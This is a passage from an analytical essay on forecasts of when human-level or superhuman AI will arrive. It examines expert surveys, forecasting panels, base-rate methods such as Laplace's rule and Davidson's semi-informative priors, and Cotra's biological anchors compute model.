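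That year was 2061 in the first wave, in 2016, and about 2060 in the second, in 2022, which had 738 respondents. It was 2047 in the third wave, in October 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 of the 18,459 people invited to that wave replied (15%). The date was 2042 in the fourth wave, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but published only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the fourth wave and received 2,052 replies (10%), which left 1,580 respondents after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

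Over eight years, the expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six between those years, according to its methodological FAQ, so some of the change could come from asking different people. That can't explain all of the decline, since the 2024 wave again covered six venues and the date still moved five years earlier.

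All three revisions moved the date earlier, which casts doubt on the previous dates. A forecaster who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. Either each round of news was a surprise, or researchers as a group react too slowly to news, in which case 2042 is also too late. Four data points are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the trend might also reverse after a few disappointing years.

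### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asks some of its respondents instead when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 wave, 774 people answered this version. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their answer as a 50% chance by 2116, about 70 years later than the answer to the question about tasks.

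| Wave | 50% chance, all tasks | 50% chance, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap should be zero or run the other way. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. In symbols, for any year t,

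P(all occupations automatable by t) ≥ P(all tasks automatable by t)

and the 50% date for occupations can't be later than the 50% date for tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the difference either, because the question tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. No individual respondent need have contradicted himself, since different people answered the two versions. But two large groups from the same population should not differ by half a century on average.

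Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks what the respondents think the world will look like between the two dates. If both dates were right, machines would be better than people at everything, including AI research, and would then do that research for two generations without automating the remaining jobs. He suspects the respondents didn't think very hard about this.

The order of the questions may have contributed to the gap. Before the question about all occupations, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon, and then an even harder job to automate, probably gives a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. This doesn't tell us which group was closer to the truth.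 Concrete examples can remind people of real obstacles, but they can also make people forget that a machine able to do AI research might remove those obstacles quickly. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

The dates at which the chance reaches 10% differ much less. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10% chance of automating all tasks by 2027 and all occupations by 2037. The surveys therefore give fairly consistent support for the claim that the chance of superhuman AI by 2056 is above 10%. Whether they support the stronger claim that it is more likely than not depends on which question is used.

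*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published by AI Impacts, combines the answers to both questions, treating them as attempts to measure the same thing and giving them equal weight. By this method, the median expert in 2023 thought full automation was 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Experts disagreed widely, with the middle half giving probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048. The newer answers would presumably give earlier dates, but anyone who quotes 2042 as what AI researchers expect is using only the question that gives the earlier date.

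A second framing effect comes from whether people are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year in which the probability will reach a stated level, such as 50%, and others for the probability that the technology will exist after a stated number of years. Someone who says the chance will reach 50% in 20 years should also say "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years, but people asked for probabilities tend to give later forecasts. One likely reason is that asking when the chance will be 50% implies that it will reach that level, while people asked how likely it is in 20 years can give a cautious low number. The published date combines both kinds of answer, so a different mix would have produced a different date.

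The exact year is nearly worthless as a measurement, because a change of wording that should make no difference moves the answer by 56 years. The difference between 2042 and 2056 is far too small for the survey to detect. The results still support rougher conclusions. Many researchers in the field take superhuman AI within two to three decades seriously, many don't, and the answers to both questions have become earlier over time.

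### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It also ran the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters misjudged the Mathematical Olympiad. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expect this if it happens.

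AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It may cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. This is more demanding than most definitions of human-level AI. It is still less than superhuman AI, since one professional in ten is better than the 90th percentile. (A footnote in the same report words the definition differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be very nearly superhuman AI.)

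The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

Headlines tend to report the 2050, but that date assumes that AGI arrives this century. To get the overall probability by 2050, we have to multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

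The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If we draw straight lines between those points, the experts' overall probability is about 33% by 2046 and 48% by 2056, and it reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters' figure is 40% by 2047. So the panel doesn't quite support "more likely than not" by mid-century, although the experts' 48% for 2056 is so close to 50% that the difference matters little.

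The multiplication is only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of answers to separate questions. Suppose three panelists give AGI an 80%, 95% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 30%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are again 80% and 50%, but multiplying each panelist's two answers gives 24%, 47.5% and 27%, with a median of 27% rather than 40%. The product is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, with those more confident that AGI will come also expecting it sooner. That seems roughly realistic, so 40% is probably not far off.

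The question is also about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as whether AGI exists. A majority might take years to accept that a system qualifies, or might never agree on the details of the definition. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute made a similar mistake in an earlier report and corrected it after critics noticed. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say by 2030 that something was true, and the report presented their answers as the probability that it would be true.

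A single median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts in the panel's first rounds came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less.

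Superforecasters seem to have changed their minds considerably since 2022. In that year's tournament, they gave only a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. They finished those forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. The probability has since about doubled, although the newer question depends on agreement among a panel rather than one person's judgement, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Superforecasters used to give a much lower probability than AI experts and now give a slightly higher one.

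### Metaculus, Cybernews and security officials

By 2023, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site open to anyone, had fallen to 2033 for the first general AI. The question defines general AI by a set of tests that a single system must pass. The system must hold a long conversation in which expert judges can't tell it from a human, answer exam questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. Given suitable robotic hands, it must also assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

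These criteria are clearer than "AGI exists", but a system could pass every test and still be unable to plan and complete a year of original research. Conversely, a system that outperformed every scientist could for a while fail one of the tests because it was clumsy with small parts. An early Metaculus date is therefore compatible with superhuman AI arriving decades later, and we can't simply average it with the panel's 2050.

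A much smaller survey produced far earlier dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had all published or contributed to papers on AI. As the Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five, so 66% think it is here or at most five years away. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for, and "a wide range" is much easier to satisfy than "practically all".

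About 13 respondents (12.7%) put superintelligence, a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of fields, more than 25 years away. The other 87% may not all expect it sooner, since some may think it can't happen at all, as 3.9% did about AGI. With so few respondents, even a perfectly random sample could easily be off by six or seven percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random. Nearly half of the respondents were in Europe, and Playtech warns against treating the results as a scientific consensus. The 5.9% who believe superintelligence already exists must mean something very different by it from most people in this debate.

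Early dates are common outside research too. In the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. The survey helps show what officials are preparing for, but it adds little evidence about when the technology will arrive. Most of the respondents know no more about AI research than the scientists in the other surveys, and they may have taken their dates from company leaders.

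### Who answers, and when they answered

Expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster, and both AI researchers and superforecasters have misjudged progress only a few years ahead. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and judges none of their forecasts especially reliable, though it notes that every group has moved its dates earlier in recent years. Superforecasters and AI experts now give medians three years apart, which is mildly reassuring, but less so because they have all been reading the same news.

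In the latest AI Impacts survey, 90% of those invited did not respond, and their views are unknown. AI Impacts argues in its FAQ that the alternatives are worse, and cites a larger survey with a 4% response rate. It also checked its 2023 sample and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. Such a check can compare response rates by country or career stage, but it can't show whether people who find AGI silly were less likely to respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that people alarmed about AI may have been overrepresented. People who worry about powerful AI would probably also give earlier dates, though someone could expect it soon and be optimistic about it.

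The sample is also biased in the other direction. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its addresses. These researchers see new systems first but have money and reputations tied to them, so leaving them out removes both information and bias. The self-selection that Armstrong found among AGI researchers is a bigger problem in surveys of narrower groups. One reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* raised it about that survey's respondents.

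All the large surveys are also out of date. The AI Impacts answers come from December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered in the spring of 2026, before OpenAI's mathematical claims of that autumn and METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. The panel's members don't usually change their minds quickly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-point scale. But before the survey closed, a model had already reached the range that the panel expected for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, so the panel seems likely to move its dates somewhat earlier.

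The panel's overall probability of AGI by 2056 would pass 50% if the experts raised the chance of AGI before 2100 from 80% to 84% and left everything else unchanged. But even if they were certain that AGI would come this century, their probability for 2046 would be only about 41%. With the 80% unchanged, all the panel's dates would have to move 11 or 12 years earlier to give AGI an even chance by 2046. The AI Impacts date moved about that far between 2022 and 2023, and by five years in the next wave.

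## What would someone who knew only the history of the field predict?

Survey answers combine everything the respondents know, and it is hard to tell which parts matter most to them. A much cruder estimate uses only the fact that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College and, 70 years later, have not succeeded. Forecasters often start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but here they need a rule that still works when there have been no successes.

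### Laplace's rule and Gott's argument

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed at the start that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally plausible. After n trials with s successes, his rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at

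(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For 5,000 years of sunrises, this gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1, according to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*.

If each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, the chance of human-level AI in the next year is 1/72. That chance falls a little with every further failure, so the chance of failing for 30 more years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 100/101, or 71/101. That leaves a 30% chance of success by 2056.

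The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed another argument, which uses only the time that has passed. Suppose we are looking at the field at a random moment between its start and its success. The fraction of that period already past is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Success comes within the next m years only if the n years so far make up more than n/(n + m) of the whole period, and the chance of that is m/(n + m). For n = 70 and m = 30, this is again 30%.

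The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they make nearly the same assumption. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects a fault in how people apply Laplace's rule to periods of time. For something that has never happened, the corrected rule gives Gott's formula if we add one imaginary success to the record.

Both methods also ignore what we knew before we started counting. If a new building has stood for a month, Gott's formula gives it a 50% chance of coming down within another month. Laplace's rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, though people already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in a year. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, argues that these high early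 odds still inflate the rule's answer today.

### Choosing a starting probability

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which is the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. He calls the result a "semi-informative prior", because f draws on general knowledge about technology but not on any details of AI. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/f + n). If we multiply the chances of failure over m further years, as before, and subtract the result from 1, we get

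P(success in the next m years) = m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

With f = 1/2 this is Laplace's rule, and 30/(2 + 70 + 30 − 1) gives the same 30%. Davidson prefers f = 1/300, which gives 30/399, or 7.5%.

| First-trial probability f | Success in the first 100 years | By 2046 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 22% | 30% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 14% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 11% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5% | 7.5% |
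| 1/1000 | 9% | 2% | 3% |

The seventy years of failure change the forecast surprisingly little. With f = 1/300, someone who had seen no failures would give human-level AI a 9% chance of arriving in the next 30 years, and the failures reduce this only to 7.5%. So people who think human-level AI is very unlikely by 2056 "because they've been trying for ages" are relying mostly on a belief that the problem was always likely to take many centuries.

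Davidson chooses f by comparing AI with several reference classes, groups of past events that resemble it in some respect. He considers the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he discounts it and arrives at a conservative value of 1/300 for f and an optimistic value of 1/50. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest an upper limit of about 1/130. As a check, he notes that scientists are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies at once. If each had a starting chance much above 1/100 a year, we should expect such breakthroughs more often than seems realistic.

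His best data come from mathematics, where a notable unsolved conjecture has had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He also considers this class the least relevant, since proving a theorem is not much like building a mind. Sempere (2023) planned to test Laplace's rule on conjectures by checking how many had been resolved after three, five and ten years. He would trust the rule less if the number fell outside its 99% interval. If even part of OpenAI's claim to have solved hundreds of open problems holds up, mathematicians' past rate of success may be a poor guide to the future rate, because AI now does some of the work.

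Different reference classes would give different answers. Davidson's reviewers suggested difficult business problems, and also ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the moon. People did reach the moon, but most of that list would justify a much lower f. AI differs from the hopeless cases because it has a large, well-funded field, and because human brains prove that general intelligence is physically possible. These differences seem a good reason to reject comparisons with teleportation, but we can't use them to choose between an f of 1/100, which gives 15% for 2056, and 1/1000, which gives 3%.

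The starting date matters much less when f is low. One could argue that attempts before about 2000 could not have succeeded, because $1 billion could not yet buy as much computing power as the brain has, by some estimates. Starting the count in 2000 raises the 2056 figure from 7.5% to 8.5% with f = 1/300, but from 30% to 53% under Laplace's rule, which is another reason not to use Laplace's rule here.

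### Years or research effort

All these calculations assign the same chance of success to 1957 and 2025, though far more people worked on AI in 2025. Muehlhauser noted in 2016 that the field had received very little investment for most of its history. He cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began. If the chance of success depends on how much work is done rather than how many years pass, most of the seventy years without success are weak evidence about the coming decades.

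The obvious remedy is to apply Gott's argument to research effort. We then assume that the present is a random point in all the work that will be needed, so that success has a 50% chance of arriving before total effort doubles, however much effort has gone in already. Statisticians call such an assumption scale-invariant. If effort has long been growing at a rate g, total effort grows at that rate too, and over 30 years it multiplies by exp(30g). The chance of success is then

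1 − exp(−30g)

If effort grows 3% a year, total effort rises about 2.5-fold by 2056 and the chance of success by then is 59%. At 10% a year, it rises 20-fold and the chance is 95%. So the same record of failure that supported an estimate of 7.5% now seems to support near certainty, without any new evidence about AI.

The field's history counts against the higher figure. The formula contains no n, so it gives the same answer in any year. Someone who used it in 1966, assuming steady growth of 10%, would have been 95% sure of success by 1996 and, after that failed, 95% sure of success by 2026. Two such misses in a row had a probability of 1 in 400. Growth of 3% fits the history better, because it gives a 59% chance of success in each period, and two misses then had a probability of about 1 in 6.

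We can also let the record decide how much to trust each clock. Suppose that in 1966 someone gave equal weight to the calendar with f = 1/300 and to research effort growing at 3%. The calendar gave an 84% chance of no success by 2026, and the effort clock gave 17%. By Bayes' theorem, which shifts weight towards whichever view was less surprised, the effort clock now deserves about 16% of the weight, and the combined chance for 2056 is about 16%. With growth at 10% the effort clock loses almost all its weight and the combined chance is only about 8%. Faster growth lowers the estimate here because it makes the past failures harder to explain. (This assumes that growth was steady. If effort grew slowly for decades and is only now growing fast, the past tells us less against the effort clock.)

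Davidson rejects this clock too, though he thinks effort matters. His version defines a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years, so that going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 1 million to 1.01 million. He justifies it with a standard economic model of research,

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. When φ is below 1, the model implies that each 1% increase in total effort raises technology by the same percentage. If every percentage step in technology is equally likely to be the one that produces human-level AI, every percentage step in effort is too.

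Counting every researcher-year equally requires φ = 1, which means that a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a fixed percentage rate forever. In the 20th century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology grew at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that φ is lower. If equal absolute steps in technology were equally promising instead, impressive breakthroughs would become more frequent with each further 1% of progress, and Davidson doesn't think they do. He also points out that if we count researcher-years and effort keeps growing exponentially, even a thousand years of failure wouldn't lower the estimated probability of success in the following year.

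With Davidson's percentage steps, a field that grows at a steady rate gets the same number of trials every year, and a faster-growing field gets more. He treats 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014, as normal. Estimates of AI's growth in his sources range from 3% to 21% a year, and he prefers 11%, based on the number of papers published in the two decades to 2019. At that rate, one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 70 years since 1956 count as 174 ordinary years and the next 30 count as 74, so the chance by 2056 is 74/(300 + 174 + 74 − 1), or about 14%. With the same 11% growth, the scale-invariant formula gives a 96% chance.

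The economic argument makes Davidson's clock better supported than the alternatives, but the argument is based on research in general and could fail for AI, for instance if AI systems start to do much of the research themselves.

### Davidson's own estimate

Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Writing in 2021, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% if trials are calendar years, 8% if they are percentage increases in research effort, and 15% if they are percentage increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. He then gave each of these three definitions of a trial an initial weight of 30%, put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and adjusted the weights because no one had built AGI by 2020.

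The result was 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% for other inputs he found plausible, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. The 2100 figure is low partly because he assumed that growth in the number of researchers and in spending on computing would slow after 2036. His central figure for 2056 must lie between 8% and 20%. Some of that probability was for years that have since passed without AGI. Given that nobody had built it by 2025, his central figure for 2036 drops to 4.6%.

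He warns that the inputs are highly subjective and that only the first significant figure is meaningful. The inputs also aren't very sensitive to definitions, so someone who applied the same method to superhuman AI might well choose the same f, even though superhuman AI is the harder goal.

### One goal or many

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model, objected that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" whose probability, f, anyone could sensibly estimate. AI research in 1957 was indeed not a discrete trial that might have produced AGI. But Davidson uses f mainly to express how likely success seemed within 50 or 100 years, and people can have a reasonable opinion about that without believing that research consists of discrete trials.

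A related worry is that AGI may require many achievements, such as good memory, long-range planning and the ability to learn from few examples, and would arrive only with the last of them. Davidson tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping its chance in the first 100 years at 25%. The chance by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because needing several achievements mostly rules out success in the early decades and so moves probability to later ones. The number of achievements still missing is also uncertain in the model, and could be only one.

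The estimate is much lower if we claim to know that several abilities are missing. Under Laplace's rule, a goal that has not been reached in 70 years of effort has a 30% chance of being reached by 2056. Two independent goals have a 9% chance of both being reached, and three have less than a 3% chance. Sceptics can reach a very low number this way, but they have to show that the missing abilities are independent. Recent systems learned to write essays, program and do mathematics through largely shared methods, which makes independence doubtful for many abilities, though perhaps not for all.

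### Evidence that the calculation ignores

Davidson describes his forecaster as someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual reports on the number of researchers, the computing power in use and whether AGI exists. In 2026 this person would give the same probability whether the best AI could only play draughts or could prove new theorems. Similarly, Arbital says that Laplace's rule for predicting the sunrise made sense only for someone who didn't know how the sun works. We know much less about the route to human-level AI than about the sun, so the base rate still deserves some weight, but it ignores most of what we have learned since 1956.

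Davidson acknowledges this. In 2021 he thought the evidence his estimate leaves out made AGI less likely in the next few years, because AI systems were nowhere near able to run a company or conduct scientific research. In 2026 this kind of evidence is much more favourable to AGI. How far it should raise the estimate for 2056 depends on whether the recent gains continue and on which abilities systems still lack.

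For someone who knew only the field's history, a probability of roughly 5% to 20% for human-level AI by 2056 seems reasonable. That range includes 10%, the threshold above which we called the chance too large to ignore, although Davidson's calendar estimate falls a little below that threshold. To get above 50% from the history alone, we would have to use the clock that has already failed twice. But the history doesn't justify more than 90% confidence that human-level AI won't arrive by 2056, unless we have good reason both to choose a low f and to ignore the growth in research.

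## Can a date be derived from computing power?

Davidson's isolated forecaster hears each year how much computing power AI researchers use, but doesn't know how much human-level AI would need. Someone who could estimate that amount could compare it with what people can afford and so estimate a date. Moravec and Kurzweil tried this using estimates of the human brain's speed. Ajeya Cotra's draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is the most detailed attempt since.

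According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra asks when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a single model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model would not have to beat the best experts at everything, so it could arrive somewhat before superhuman AI.

### What AI needs and what people can afford

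An AI model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts them until the model does well on examples. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took roughly 10^23 operations to train, or 1 followed by 23 zeros.

Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters also use a second quantity, effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 operations and algorithms a hundred times as efficient as those of 2020. The effective compute is 10^28, because a developer in 2020 would have needed 10^28 operations for the same result. The supply in year t is therefore

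E(t) = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

Nobody knows how much effective compute transformative AI needs, so Cotra considers six hypotheses, which she calls anchors because each starts from a fact about biology. The probability that the supply is large enough in year t is a weighted sum:

P(t) = w₁F₁(E(t)) + w₂F₂(E(t)) + … + w₆F₆(E(t))

Here w is the weight she gives an anchor, and F is the probability that E(t) operations or fewer are enough if that anchor is the right one.

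| Anchor | What training would have to match | Middle estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | a brain-sized model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
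| Long horizon | a brain-sized model that learns from examples lasting weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | something larger still | – | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumes a brain does about 10^15 operations per second. A person takes about a billion seconds to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 operations. She multiplies this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more practice than people do. For example, AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then rules out amounts of computation so small that some company would already have paid for them and made a fortune, which raises the middle estimate to 10^28.

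The evolution anchor multiplies the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first nerve cells by the computation all animals perform per second. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm, performing 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at once. The product is 10^41 operations.

The three horizon anchors estimate what it would cost to train a model somewhat more powerful than a brain with the methods of 2020. The formula is

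training compute = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, about 10^16, and H is the length of experience in one training example. The rest, K × P^α, is the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters P. If a model can learn all it needs by predicting the next word, H is about a second. If it has to practise projects whose success only becomes clear after a year, each example costs tens of millions of times more. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor also assumes very long examples, but it needs far fewer of them because the model has only 750 million parameters instead of hundreds of trillions.

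The weights are personal judgements. Cotra says someone could defend giving "none of these" 25% rather than 10%, but she doesn't see how anyone could defend 50%. Machines already recognise objects after far less computation than evolution took to produce that ability. By her estimate, AlphaStar's entire training used about as much computation as the world's animals performed in less than a second.

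Because the anchors differ by as much as 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), people have also argued about how to combine them. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that David Roodman's main criticism was of the report's "ecumenical" approach. The discussion there mentions a standard alternative for two bell-shaped estimates of one quantity. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, produces a single, narrower estimate. That method suits two noisy measurements of the same thing, but the anchors based on one lifetime and on all of evolution can't both be roughly right. A weighted sum seems better here, though *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that it leaves a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude.

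On the supply side, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches that cap. The resulting probability of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

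### Does the brain tell us anything about the need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, Alexander notes that Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did.

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the amount of computation a job takes depends on the method. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so a brain has to do very many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A brain also spends much of its energy pumping ions in and out of nerve fibres, and he puts its energy use at about half a million times the physical minimum. An engineer working with a different device has no reason to need the same number of operations. So Moravec couldn't work out when human-level AI would arrive from his hardware forecast, even though the forecast was accurate.

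Yudkowsky also used Go to argue against the assumption of smooth algorithmic progress. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every two to three years, researchers in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as it used. But in 2006 researchers were just starting to learn how to train networks with many layers, and it is hard to believe that 16 times the hardware would have made up for the lack of ideas developed over the next ten years.

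This seems a good argument against taking 2050, or any other single year, seriously, but a worse one for long timelines. If we can learn little from brains about how much computing power superhuman AI would need, the amount could be far below the biological anchors as well as far above them, and Yudkowsky's points about biology's inefficiency are reasons to think it is below.

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics named. His post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* argues that the method can still give a rough latest date. Training one gigantic model by trial and error is about the crudest way to build transformative AI, so if that becomes affordable in some year, cleverer methods have probably worked by then. This bound only requires that the training take less computation than some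 very generous amount, such as all the computation in evolution, so the brain doesn't have to be a good guide.

The bound can still fail because, as Karnofsky accepts in *Forecasting transformative AI*, computing power may not be what holds AI back. Researchers would also have to give a model an enormous number of tries at tasks such as original science, and they might find no practical way to do it. Nor does the bound limit how early AI could come.

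### How the inputs have held up

Alexander revisits the report six years after it appeared in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relies on John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years. Cotra, and Davidson in a later version of her model, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because training compute grew at a rate that was coincidentally also 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

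Cotra's model was close on spending and on the price of computing, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by only 30% a year, not 200%. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at an ability that no model has yet. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress is ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image recognition, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

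Cotra's middle estimates of the compute required are about 12 orders of magnitude above what GPT-3 used. Effective compute would take 22 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, or 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the measured growth into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030.

Alexander concludes that the anchors were about right and the growth rate was wrong. His claim about the growth rate is well supported, but nobody can check the anchors until somebody trains a transformative model. He does think the short-horizon anchor, which assumes training examples lasting seconds, is already "ruled out" because AI systems now do tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. If a model trained largely on predicting the next word can do an hour's work, that counts in favour of the short-horizon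 anchor. Effective compute is also still below that anchor's middle estimate of 10^31, since growth of 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 gives about 10^29 in 2026.

### How long can the supply keep growing?

Estimates of current growth differ. Epoch has also estimated that the training compute of the largest models grows about 5-fold a year. After a decade, that rate would give about 27 times as much compute as growth of 3.6-fold a year.

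Estimates of algorithmic progress differ much more, from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. After ten years those two rates are 13 orders of magnitude apart, as large as the gap between the computation in one lifetime and in all of evolution. The estimates partly measure different things, since a new method may save a great deal of computation on a hard mathematics benchmark and almost none on everyday text. The highest ones can't simply go into Cotra's model. If algorithms had improved 60-fold a year since 2020, effective compute would now be about 10^37, above four of her six middle estimates, and under her model transformative AI would more likely than not be here already. Either such rapid progress doesn't carry over to transformative AI, or transformative AI needs much more compute than she thought.

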